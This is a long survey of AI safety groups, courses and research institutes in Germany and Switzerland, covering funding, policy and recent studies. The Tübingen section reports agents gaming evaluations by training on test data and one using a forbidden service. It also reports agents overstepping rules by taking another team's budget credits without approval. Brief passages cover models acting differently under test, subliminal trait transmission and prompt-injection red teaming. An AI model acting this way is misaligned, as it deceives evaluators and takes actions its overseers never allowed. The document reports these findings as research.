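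SAIGE acknowledged that its participants might not be good enough for the major AI safety organizations and might return to ordinary technology jobs, in which case it expected its impact to be "near zero". Its answer was to select participants strictly for ability and shared values. This should raise the share who find jobs in AI safety, but such people are also the most likely to have entered the field without SAIGE.

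Another listed risk was that Wang might burn out and the project might stall. For most of its first year, then, SAIGE had much the same weakness as the student groups it was meant to improve on. It planned to register as an association, which could outlast its founder, but this depended on funding.

### The argument about unused talent

SAIGE bases its case on the claim that "virtually none" of Germany's best technical graduates go into AI safety, "simply because they lack the context and infrastructure". According to SAIGE, they take ordinary industry jobs instead, for example in mechanical engineering, which employs 1.3 million people. SAIGE also says that 35 percent of German master's degrees are in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, against an EU average of 25 percent, and that the country has about 300,000 students a year in these subjects.

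Very few of the 300,000 students almost certainly go into AI safety, but the same would be true in any country because the field is tiny. Even if 300 of them entered it every year, that would be only one in a thousand, and 22 mentors could not easily train them all. SAIGE does not compare the share of German graduates in AI safety with the share from, say, Britain or France, which it would need to do to show that Germany wastes more talent than other countries.

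The explanation is more doubtful. It was probably a fair description a few years ago, but by 2026 students at several universities could study the subject for credit:

- The course in mAI alignment lab's *teaching* at the University of Bonn, in winter 2025/26, consisted of weekly readings and discussions followed by a technical project and a six-page report.
- Students in Saarland University's *LLM safety (UdS, Winter 25-26)* presented recent papers on alignment, attacks on language models and related subjects.
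- The seminar in University of Freiburg's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* followed a textbook by the American AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, chapter by chapter.
- University of Tübingen's *AI Safety*, a lecture course with exercises in summer 2026, was for master's students in machine learning, computer science and related fields.

The Bonn course follows nearly the same sequence as a student group, but the university gives credit for it and a staff member is responsible for it. It is therefore less likely to disappear when a few students graduate.

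These courses still reach few people. RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* had 20 places, and much of it covered robustness, explainability, bias and privacy, which are closer to trustworthy AI than to catastrophic risk. A mechanical engineering student at a university without such a course could easily graduate without hearing of AI safety.

Language may also be an obstacle. The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, and SAIGE worries that engineers will associate it with industrial standards and the TÜV, which certifies cars and machines. Engineers might then mistake AI safety for dull compliance work. Martin Milbradt, a community builder in Berlin, wanted more material in German, and SAIGE had twelve volunteer translators by early 2026.

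SAIGE has better evidence that infrastructure is lacking. It turned away 47 would-be mentors because it lacked the capacity for them. Some of their projects may have been weak, but it seems likely that more people were willing to supervise beginners than anyone in Germany could organize. This supports the case for paying a few organizers.

But mentors cannot do much about the shortage of jobs in Germany. Pivotal Research, which runs a fellowship in London for people entering the field, lists the British government's AI security institute, Google DeepMind and the research centre GovAI among its former fellows' employers. All three are based in Britain. MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) advertised another well-known fellowship, in London and in Berkeley, California, for the autumn of 2026. It offered $5,000 a month, housing, meals, help with immigration and a further $8,000 a month for computing.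 A German graduate who gets a place on either fellowship is therefore likely to leave the country, at least for some months.

SAIGE gives a MATS fellowship as an example of a successful outcome, so it could succeed by its own measure without adding anyone to the AI safety workforce in Germany. This approach is reasonable if the aim is to reduce a global risk, but it does little to give Germany its own experts and makes the local groups harder to sustain.

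Several of SAIGE's supporters gave explanations other than a lack of context. Naci Cankaya wrote that the "brain drain has been massive lately" and that the talent was there but funding was lacking. People who emigrate to work on AI safety evidently already know about the field. Robert Kralisch, an organizer of the research programme AI Safety Camp, thought that German culture discourages risky career choices. MATS lasts only ten weeks, so an engineer with a permanent contract has good reason to hesitate before joining. Its pay is not obviously a deterrent, since a stipend of $5,000 a month with free housing is generous for a new graduate.

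Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a MATS researcher who applied to mentor at the incubator, described a mixture of these causes. Some people leave Germany because there is so little infrastructure, while many others take different work where they already live or never learn that AI safety is an option. This is more plausible than SAIGE's "simply because" explanation. Courses and mentors can help people who have never heard of the field, but those who want to work in it without moving to London would need more employers in Germany.

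## Zurich: a local group beside ETH and company laboratories

In Zurich, an AI safety group can recruit people who already build advanced AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, and researchers at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal technical university, study the security of language models. But most public information about the OpenAI and Anthropic offices concerns making models more capable, so people who want a job in AI safety may still have to leave Zurich.

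### Zurich AI Safety

Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) began as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment (ZAIA). According to its advertisement for a director, it has also organized talks, courses and social events since 2022, and it had a team of seven volunteers by early 2026. At least one open-air meetup, *AI Futures Unplugged*, still used the ZAIA name. The event page lists 57 attendees, counted in the same uncertain way as attendance in Berlin.

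Newcomers usually start with an introductory course. At *AI Safety Intro Evening*, held in ETH's main building, students presented a six-week programme on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The event page lists 53 attendees. Seven people registered for *ML Bootcamp study group*, which planned to work through exercises from ARENA, a training camp in the programming skills that safety researchers need. Its organizers offered this reduced version because the official camp admits so few applicants.

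ZAIS's paper reading group is for people who already know the field. Twelve people attended one session on subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. In the best-known experiment, researchers made a model prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second copy of the original model on them, and the copy also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, but the effect generally did not occur when the two models had different base models.

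Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and this result suggests that removing whatever looks suspicious is not enough to make such data safe. Zurich AI Safety's programme also included unfinished research by Isaia Gisler on the same effect in natural language, which is closer to ordinary practice because developers train on far more prose than lists of numbers.

Sixteen people attended another session on Anthropic's report about the alignment risks of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that worried German banks. In its invitation, Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) wrote that the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic had therefore withheld the model from general release and let selected organizations use it to repair their software first. ZAIS suggested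 four parts of the report as reading and planned to start with a summary.

A company's risk report is harder to discuss than an experiment like the owl one, which other researchers can repeat. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic and its partners could use Mythos Preview at the time, so participants could ask whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but could not check most of that evidence. Even so, this is well beyond an introductory course and probably close to an advanced university seminar.

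The group can sometimes question researchers about their own work. Alex Lloyd presented a paper, written with colleagues from Apollo Research, on training models not to scheme, that is, not to secretly pursue their own aims. Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) lists 23 attendees for that session. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for such behaviour, also has people at PEAKS, the coworking space where ZAIS offers its director a desk.

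### A series for newcomers

AI Futures is a series of talks with group discussions that requires no background knowledge. Zurich AI Safety says it drew up to 40 new participants per session in 2025. The first evening of the 2026 series was about predicting when AI might transform society, and its page lists 67 attendees. The group's calendar had marked the evening as nearly full.

The second evening, on the economy after AGI, also had 67 attendees, and the calendar lists Effective Altruism Switzerland as its organizer. One question in Zurich AI Safety's *AI Futures* (2026) was what breaks when "labour and capital become the same thing". At present, a company that wants to double its output usually has to hire people as well as buy machines. If it could buy software to do the staff's work, people who live on wages would have less bargaining power. The third evening, on what civilization might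 look like after AGI, had 47 attendees.

An earlier version of the series, also called *AI Futures*, had six parts, with separate evenings for the alignment problem and for governance. The 2026 version had five parts. It combined alignment and governance in one evening, *AI Futures*, and gave a whole evening to the economy, which left less time for the subject the group exists to promote. ZAIS may have thought that newcomers care more about their jobs, in which case an evening on the economy would be a sensible way to attract them.

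### From volunteers to a paid director

Zurich AI Safety's largest event in 2025 was *Zurich AI Safety Day*, a one-day conference held with BlueDot Impact on 27 September. It offered talks on technical research and governance, and a fair where organizations looked for staff and collaborators. Over 350 people applied and more than 200 took part, about as many as at AI Safety Berlin's largest event, although Zurich is a much smaller city. Representatives came from more than 20 organizations, including the British government's AI Security Institute.

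In *Swiss AI Safety Days 2026* (2026), an announcement meant to attract people to the next conference, the organizers reported an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 for the previous one and wrote that 80 percent of participants left with concrete next steps for their careers. They did not mention how many had since taken those steps. They planned the next conference for two days at ETH in November 2026 and hoped for more than 300 participants and 30 organizations.

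Volunteers ran these events, but in 2025 ZAIS was looking for money to pay a director. By early 2026 it had a grant for one full-time post at 75,000 Swiss francs a year, starting in May and lasting 14 months, until about the middle of 2027. The director was to advise people on their careers, approach experienced staff at companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft, manage the volunteers, and raise further funding.

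The post is a bet that experienced engineers in Zurich will change fields if someone talks to them individually. They would be more useful than beginners because they could do or supervise research almost at once. The director was to refer people to MATS, but experienced engineers may be reluctant to give up a very good salary for a programme like that.

### Research at ETH

ETH does some of its AI security work through the Swiss AI Initiative, which it runs with EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne. The initiative names Carmela Troncoso and Florian Tramèr as the professors for language model security, red teaming and privacy. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. For example, a researcher might hide an instruction in a web page to see whether an AI assistant reading the page follows that instruction instead of its user's.

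The initiative has a separate area for "human-AI alignment", under Elliott Ash and Caglar Gulcehre. Most of this research is useful even if a catastrophe is unlikely. A bank, for example, would want to stop hidden instructions, and the same defence could later protect a system that controls something more dangerous. ZAIS asked its future director to find ETH professors and doctoral researchers whose work is relevant to AI safety, which suggests that the group still had fairly loose ties to the university.

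A separate research association, EuroSafeAI, is registered in Uetikon am See, a village on Lake Zurich. Its stated purpose, according to Onlineinfo.ch's *EuroSafeAI* (2026), is to promote the safety and responsible development of AI through research and knowledge exchange. Members of its governing bodies are unpaid, and one of them, Zhijing Jin, has a registered address in Tübingen.

### COMPL-AI: turning a law into test scores

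In October 2024 ETH researchers, LatticeFlow AI and INSAIT released COMPL-AI, a set of tests that estimates how well language models meet the AI Act's requirements. LatticeFlow AI is a company that grew out of ETH, and INSAIT is a Bulgarian research institute created in partnership with ETH and EPFL. According to INSAIT (2024), the release included the first technical interpretation of the Act, and anyone could use the software for free.

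The Act uses words such as "robustness", which a computer cannot measure directly, so the researchers derived more specific technical requirements from these principles. A robust model, for instance, should not give a different answer because a question contains a spelling mistake. The researchers then matched the requirements to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and converted the results into scores between 0 and 1.

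In a simplified example, a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After a tester adds spelling mistakes to every question, the model answers 720 of those 800 correctly and none of the others. It kept 90 percent of its correct answers, so the tester gives it 0.9 for robustness. Another tester might count how often the model gave the same answer both times, right or wrong. If it repeated 150 of its 200 original mistakes, it gave the same answer to 870 of the 1,000 questions and scores 0.87. Both are reasonable measures of robustness, and the Act does not specify which to use.

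The team first tested 12 prominent language models. Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?* describes the results as a measure of how well the models complied with the "likely requirements" of the Act, many of which did not yet apply. The models seemed to meet the Act's requirements in some areas and fall short in others, most clearly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness.

The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations* reports significant gaps in both the models and the benchmarks. A developer can try to fix a model that gives unfair answers, but if a requirement has no good test, the developer cannot show that even a perfect model meets it.

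The partners have since rebuilt the software on Inspect, a testing tool from Britain's AI security institute that many other researchers use. *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes a suite of 23 benchmarks "and growing", with a public leaderboard of the latest results. Users can test a model on their own computers or through a provider's online service. The partners also invite outsiders to propose new benchmarks and new links between the law and the tests. These additions should improve the framework, but they may make scores from 2024 impossible to compare with later ones.

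A high score does not show that a company complies with the law. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* calls COMPL-AI "unofficial", and the authorities and, in the end, the courts decide what the Act means, not ETH or its partners. Some of the Act's duties also fall on the company and have little to do with how a model answers questions. For example, providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and have a policy on copyright.

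The Act also sets no passing scores. A robustness score of 0.9 might be enough for a chatbot that suggests recipes but far too low for software that sorts job applications. Because the tests are public, a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and raise its score without making it more reliable.

COMPL-AI is still useful because developers can use it to compare models and find weaknesses before a regulator does, but it falls mostly under what German officials would call trustworthy AI.

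### What the companies do in Zurich

Of the three companies, Anthropic has the best-documented safety work in Zurich, though that work is part of building its products. The office opened under Neil Houlsby with a focus on multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, according to Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic appoints leading AI researcher Neil Houlsby to lead their Zurich office*. This is mainly work on what models can do. One list of vacancies, Anthropic's *Join our team*, included a Zurich research post in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The safeguards team's posts in the same list were in American cities.

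Another Zurich vacancy, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training*, was closer to AI safety. The job was in the later stage of training, in which developers turn the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Anthropic wrote that this training improves its models' "capabilities, alignment, and safety". One engineer may well work on all three, so it is impossible to say how much of the job is safety work.

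In September 2026 Anthropic also sought someone in Zurich to train models for cybersecurity using reinforcement learning (*Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)*, 2026). This too could be called safety work, but a model that is better at finding security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

OpenAI opened its Zurich office with three researchers from Google DeepMind, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai. heise online's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland* described them as specialists in multimodal AI. OpenAI said that multimodal research was central to its goal of general AI that is "safe, accessible and useful for all people", but this statement of aims does not show that it had a safety team in Zurich. All three researchers left for Meta in 2025.

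Google has long had a large site in the city, and ZAIS made a particular effort to recruit Google employees. Google DeepMind describes its AGI safety and alignment team as its main group for technical work on severe harms from AI. It is unclear whether anyone on that team works in Zurich.

Staff at company laboratories may still help the local group by giving talks, supervising students or explaining how AI developers work internally, and some may later move into safety research. But a graduate who joins one of these offices to reduce catastrophic risk could easily spend most of their time improving models' image understanding.

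### Policy and training

Pour Demain, a think tank with staff in Switzerland and Brussels, works full time on AI safety policy. For 2026 it sought a new head of its AI programme, based in Brussels or Bern, to lead a team of four or five people. The duties listed in Pour Demain's *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead* included pressing for strong implementation of the EU Code of Practice, seeking more funding for research on safe AI, and preparing for the international AI summit that Switzerland expects to host in Geneva in 2027.

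Pour Demain told applicants that it had contributed "substantial inputs" to the development of the Code. It did not name a passage that had changed as a result, and an organization recruiting staff has a strong incentive to describe its influence generously. The size of its team is better evidence of its role. Even four or five people is a large team in a field where many groups have no paid staff.

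The main training body, the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), has left Switzerland. It began as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland and ran a summer fellowship for people who wanted to research global catastrophic risks. CHERI (2023) advertised eight weeks in Geneva and mentioned its close connections with policy organizations there. In 2024 it renamed itself Pivotal Research and held the next fellowship in London (Pivotal Research, 2024). Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $286,500 for the summer programme.

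The fellowship was still running in London in 2026. The move may have been good for the fellows, but Switzerland lost a programme that had brought young researchers to Geneva. ZAIS now sends people abroad.

Other bodies occasionally take up the subject. At the University of Zurich, the Digital Society Initiative's *AI, Culture and Society Reading Group* chose a text on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal for an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. The institute is an American organization and among the most pessimistic about AI. The annual AI Policy Summit, which the company RegHorizon and an ETH centre founded in 2019, covers AI policy much more broadly.

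### Working from outside the EU

Switzerland has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. According to a University of Zurich law course description, the Swiss government decided to apply and adapt existing laws instead. People in Bern who want binding rules for the developers of the most capable models therefore have no Swiss bill to improve. The obvious alternative is to try to influence EU law, although Switzerland has no vote on it. This helps explain why a think tank with Swiss staff also has people in Brussels.

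The EU's AI Act applies to a Zurich firm that sells an AI model in Germany, just as it does to an American firm. ETH researchers and a local company therefore had good reason to build a test for the Act, even though it is foreign law.

Switzerland is a member of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The organization has drawn up an international convention on AI, and its Secretary General said in Davos in January 2026 that he looked forward to Swiss ratification (Council of Europe, *digitalswitzerland WEF 2026 lunch event*, 2026). The convention mainly covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and would not create a Swiss authority to test advanced models.

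The Geneva summit is a better opportunity for groups concerned with catastrophic risk, because the host can help set the agenda. In 2025 ZAIS listed a "safety-aligned focus" for the summit among its aims. Officials were also asking for ideas, and in April 2026 Ambassadors Thomas Schneider and Markus Reubi helped moderate an invitation-only discussion with people from research, industry and civil society. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) collected the results for a meeting in Bern less than two weeks later.

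Safety groups will have to compete with technological sovereignty for political attention. Sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology, became a political priority in Switzerland in 2025, Swissinfo reported. A politician who worries that American companies operate the country's basic digital services may want more Swiss AI soon, without necessarily wanting strict safety tests.

Swiss immigration rules also limit whom these groups can hire. ZAIS could consider only citizens of Switzerland, the EU or the European Free Trade Association for its director's post, unless an applicant already had a Swiss work permit. This excluded most experienced organizers from Britain and the United States, where much of the field works.

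## Research institutes in Tübingen and Saarbrücken

Some of Germany's few jobs in AI safety are at research institutes in Tübingen and Saarbrücken. In Tübingen, new groups have studied deceptive models and the automation of AI research since 2025. The institutes in and around Saarbrücken are much larger and mostly describe their work as trustworthy AI.

### The Tübingen groups

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a non-profit company for basic AI research, closely tied to the city's Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Three of the twelve groups listed in its *Research Groups* have "safe" or "safety" in their names. The others work on subjects such as computer vision and the mathematics of training.

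Maksym Andriushchenko's AI Safety and Alignment group started on 1 September 2025, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. It mainly studies agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* lists four doctoral students. In January 2026 the group received $1,000,000 from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*, 2026).

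Andriushchenko's current priorities are more specific than the group's official description. In *Maksym Andriushchenko*, a MATS profile for people who want to work with him, he lists the risks of automating AI research and the "bottlenecks to recursive self-improvement", meaning anything that might slow down a process in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one.

Sahar Abdelnabi's group, COMPASS, followed a month later. It studies how several agents behave when they work together, as well as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while keeping other goals. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Cooperative Machine Intelligence for People-Aligned Safe Systems* lists two doctoral students and two interns in the group. The third group, led by Jonas Geiping, investigates whether technical solutions to safety and security problems are feasible.

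AI safety funding reached Tübingen before the newer groups were founded. Open Philanthropy, since renamed, recommended two three-year grants for robustness research at the University of Tübingen: $590,000 for Wieland Brendel's work and $300,000 for Matthias Hein's. Their work could equally be classed as trustworthy AI, whereas the newer groups have safety as their main purpose.

### Can AI agents train other models?

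If AI systems could do most AI research themselves, progress might become too fast for people to supervise. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an agent can do one part of that research, post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

Each agent received a small raw model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor. It had to find its own training data and choose a training method. It was not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the scoring software or substitute a different model. Four raw models and seven tests, ranging from school mathematics to health advice, made 28 combinations. Another AI model checked the runs for cheating, and any run that broke the rules received the raw model's score.

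The average gives more weight to tests on which ordinary post-training helps less. For example, the companies' own post-training raised the score in school mathematics by 66.6 points but in graduate-level science by only 27.7, so one point in science counts about 2.4 times as much as one in school mathematics.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2 percent, while the official versions that companies had post-trained scored 51.1 percent. The untrained models scored 7.5 percent, or 18.1 percent when they saw a few worked examples before each question. Much of the agents' improvement may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, which Rank and colleagues consider the easy part.

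The agents did better on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89 percent on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67 percent. Google had trained its version to do many other things as well, so this does not show that the agent was better at training models overall.

Some agents also cheated. In one round of checks, the AI judge raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Twelve concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which in one case renamed copied test functions but kept their content. Separately, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's service. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the model.

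They also suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, was flagged most often. The evidence is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6 percent and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 were also flagged but scored only about 10 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 also had more chances to be flagged, because it had 84 runs, three times as many as Kimi K2.5 or MiniMax M2.5.

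The experiment was also limited to ten hours on one processor, far less than companies use, and the AI judge can produce both false positives and false negatives. The results date from March 2026, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised scores on the same benchmark, for instance by organizing the agent's search for data.

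### When agents take shortcuts

Some goals help with almost any other goal. A switched-off agent cannot finish any task, and more money or computing power usually helps. Many arguments about catastrophic risk therefore include the prediction that capable agents will resist shutdown and gather resources unless developers prevent it.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, looked for such behaviour in ordinary office work. The first two authors are at the universities of Bielefeld and Bochum, and Coefficient Giving supported the study. In one of their seven tasks, a cloud service's budget is running out, and an agent has to keep the service from slowing down. The agent may reduce the service's computing use or request an extension. It could also take credits from another team, which the rules forbid without approval from the finance department.

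The researchers ran eight versions of each task three times per model, for a total of 168 runs on each of ten models, or 1,680 overall. They counted what an agent did to the files and accounts, so it could not improve its record by describing its behaviour favourably.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The differences between versions are more informative than the average:

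| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The official route no longer works | +15.7 |
| The rules allow the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The task is described as critical | 0.0 |
| An allowed shortcut no longer helps | −7.6 |

Every row except the last compares a version of the task with the standard one, in which agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. Blocking the official route raised the number to 37. In one blocked run, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

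So the agents responded to whether a shortcut was useful, but hardly at all to dramatic language about the stakes. This fits the theory about useful goals, but also the simpler explanation that companies train models to finish tasks and some models try too hard. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the rules cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

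The 5.1 percent includes two versions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it isn't a rate of disobedience. The reported differences imply that these two versions account for 18 of the 86 cases. The figure also depends heavily on how many versions block the official route, a number the researchers chose. They warn against treating their results as estimates of risk in real use, where tasks last longer and mistakes affect real people.

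*SysAdmin* (2026), a separate study of power-seeking, found a rate of 1.82 percent. Human reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 cases that an AI judge had flagged. The two studies' tasks and definitions differ too much for a direct comparison, but both found such behaviour uncommon in the models they tested.

### The institutes in and around Saarbrücken

The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security is a public research centre for computer security, and AI is only one of its subjects. In 2019 it became a full member of the Helmholtz Association, which runs Germany's large national research centres. CISPA is growing towards 1,000 employees, and its planned campus in St. Ingbert, near Saarbrücken, will have room for more than 1,600 people, including start-up staff, according to CISPA (2026).

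CISPA researcher Mario Fritz coordinates ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, whose subjects include robustness and privacy. The network had 26 members before 15 more joined, according to CISPA's *15 research institutions and universities join "ELSA"* (2025). ELSA has also given twelve small companies €60,000 each, according to a release on the German science news service idw.

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, has been a non-profit partnership between the state and companies since 1988, with a site in Saarbrücken and several elsewhere. In September 2023 it launched CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI, to develop guarantees that AI systems perform exactly as their designers intended (DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2023)). CERTAIN also works on certification. It is a consortium with outside partners but is legally part of DFKI.

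A guarantee is easiest to give when someone can specify exactly what a machine must do. For a robot arm, the guarantee might be a proof that the arm always stops before it touches a person. Nobody can specify a good chatbot answer as completely, so the approach is much harder to apply to the general-purpose models that worry AI safety researchers.

CERTAIN's researchers also study human oversight, meaning when and how a person can step in while a system is running. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which CERTAIN board member Kevin Baum wrote with colleagues, applies this to AI agents and to the duties in the AI Act. Baum also helped develop the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) at a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Saarland.

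DFKI's site in Darmstadt does some AI safety research. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) tested 40 language models with 15,000 prompts in each of five languages and found that a model can be safe in one language and unsafe in another. A company that tests its chatbot only in English could easily miss unsafe behavior in other languages.

### Comparing models fairly

The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems has sites in Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern. Its researchers have improved methods for comparing two models, which are basic tools in both AI safety and trustworthy AI.

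A language model usually chooses each next word partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A difference between two models' scores may therefore be due to chance. Evaluators usually address this by asking many more questions, which takes time and money. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, asked whether using the same random numbers for both models would help.

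Suppose that model A answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time and model B 70 percent. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1, and each model is right if the number is below its own rate. If both models use the same number, their results differ only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.7, where only B is right. If each has its own number, B alone is right 28 percent of the time and A alone 18 percent. The average difference is 10 percentage points either way, but its variance, the usual measure of noise, is 0.09 with a shared number and 0.45 with separate numbers. A tester using separate numbers therefore needs five times as many answers for the same precision.

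Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved the general rule behind this. For the models' scores R_A and R_B,

Var(separate) = Var(shared) + 2 · Cov(R_A, R_B),

where the first two terms are the variance of the score difference with separate and with shared numbers. The last is the covariance under shared numbers, which is positive if the two models tend to be right on the same questions and draws. Sharing therefore helps most when the models are similar.

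On computer science questions, comparing two of Meta's Llama models of different sizes took 40 percent fewer answers when both used the same random numbers, and comparing very similar models took up to 75 percent fewer. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge answers to 500 open questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself when the models used separate random numbers, but ranked first alone when they shared them.

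The method has little effect if two models are very different. It also requires both models to divide text into the same units, and models from different companies often do not. The ranking experiment used one set of questions and an AI judge, whose preferences may differ from people's. The method's most obvious use is for a company to check whether a small change has made its own model better or worse, which could in principle include checking whether the model has become less safe.

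### Is it one field?

Researchers in Tübingen speak of catastrophic risk much more often than those in Saarbrücken. Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi, in Tübingen, study self-improving AI and deceptive models. In Saarbrücken, DFKI's head, Antonio Krüger, who represents Germany on the International AI Safety Report, sees the greatest danger in faulty systems that gradually influence society. DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) mentions loss of human control only as a controversial point.

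DFKI also presents trustworthy AI as an economic opportunity, and in a 2026 release on idw it described trust as the foundation for creating economic value. According to DFKI's *2nd Trusted AI Day sends a strong signal for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Saarland's economics minister, Jürgen Barke, called trustworthy AI a decisive factor for the region's future as a research location. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* reports that researchers from DFKI and CISPA based their plan for a national AI safety institute on the principle "not to slow down, but to enable".

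The wording depends partly on the audience. A profile by the American funder Schmidt Sciences lists Maksym Andriushchenko, head of the Tübingen safety group, under a programme called "Science of Trustworthy AI".

Both can reasonably be treated as one field, since they use many of the same methods and people move between them. Andriushchenko studied at Saarland University and in Tübingen, and Abdelnabi took a doctorate at CISPA. A method for comparing models works whether the test is about fairness or shutdown. Both also study human oversight, since an official who cannot stop a faulty benefits system has much the same problem as an engineer who cannot stop an agent.

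The case against certification starts from the possibility that a model behaves well only when it is being tested. Certification assumes that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour afterwards. This is reasonable for most software, so a researcher who works on credit scoring has little reason to question it, but a researcher worried about deceptive models has to start by questioning it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their records for signs that an agent had noticed the test and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. They could not rule out that agents in other runs had noticed without writing it down.

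The difference in outlook affects what people study. Researchers in Tübingen ask what an agent will do when nobody has told it to misbehave, while those at CERTAIN more often ask how a developer can show that a system meets a requirement. The two groups are close enough to share students, methods and conferences. But counting all of CISPA's and DFKI's AI researchers as working on catastrophic risk would greatly overestimate how many people in Germany do so.

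### Public money and short grants

The public institutes have far more money than the associations. In June 2026 the federal research ministry and the Saarland government decided to give CISPA about €45 million more a year, permanently, from 2029/30 (Klöckner 2026, in *Major funding decision*). The increase still has to be added to the Helmholtz Association's regular budget. The annual increase is about 125 times what EA Germany expected to spend on its core activities in 2024, though it will fund all kinds of computer security research.

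Public money does not always pay for permanent posts, because many grants are for fixed-term projects. Public grants were DFKI's largest source of income in 2025, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). CERTAIN received money from the EU's regional development fund through a project called toCERTAIN, as Hannover Messe's *On the trail of Isaac Asimov* reports. That project also supported Baum's work on oversight, as did two projects funded by the federal research ministry and a grant from the German Research Foundation, the main public funder of university research.

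The Tübingen safety group relies partly on Coefficient Giving, the American funder that also supports EA Germany. The $1 million the group received would have covered EA Germany's core costs for more than two years. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, both would suffer, but Andriushchenko would still have colleagues and an established institute from which to apply for other money. Doctoral students also usually stay for three or four years, which is long enough to finish several studies and much longer than most student group organizers stay.

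## KIRA, an AI policy think tank in Berlin

KIRA is a Berlin think tank whose staff write policy proposals for the German government and have helped write the International AI Safety Report. The name is short for Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen (Centre for AI Risks and Impacts). It is much smaller than the research institutes in Tübingen and Saarbrücken, and receives less than €200,000 a year in donations. Since 2023 it has moved from calling for rules on AI models to calling for a state-run security institute and much more German computing power.

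### The founder and two colleagues

Daniel Privitera founded KIRA in 2023 while working on a doctorate at the University of Oxford. KIRA's first entry in the Bundestag lobby register, from January 2024, lists one other person who lobbied for it, Anton Leicht, who had worked for a member of parliament until the end of 2022. The third main figure is Philip Fox, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Humboldt University in Berlin. By 2026 Fox was KIRA's European AI Policy Lead and advised European governments, according to *Dr Philip Fox*, a speaker profile on aidaq.berlin.

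KIRA is a *gemeinnützige Unternehmergesellschaft*, a small non-profit company with limited liability. Shareholders control it, whereas members elect the board of an association like EA Germany. Privitera, the managing director, can therefore probably change KIRA's direction faster than an association could change its own, but KIRA's supporters have no vote.

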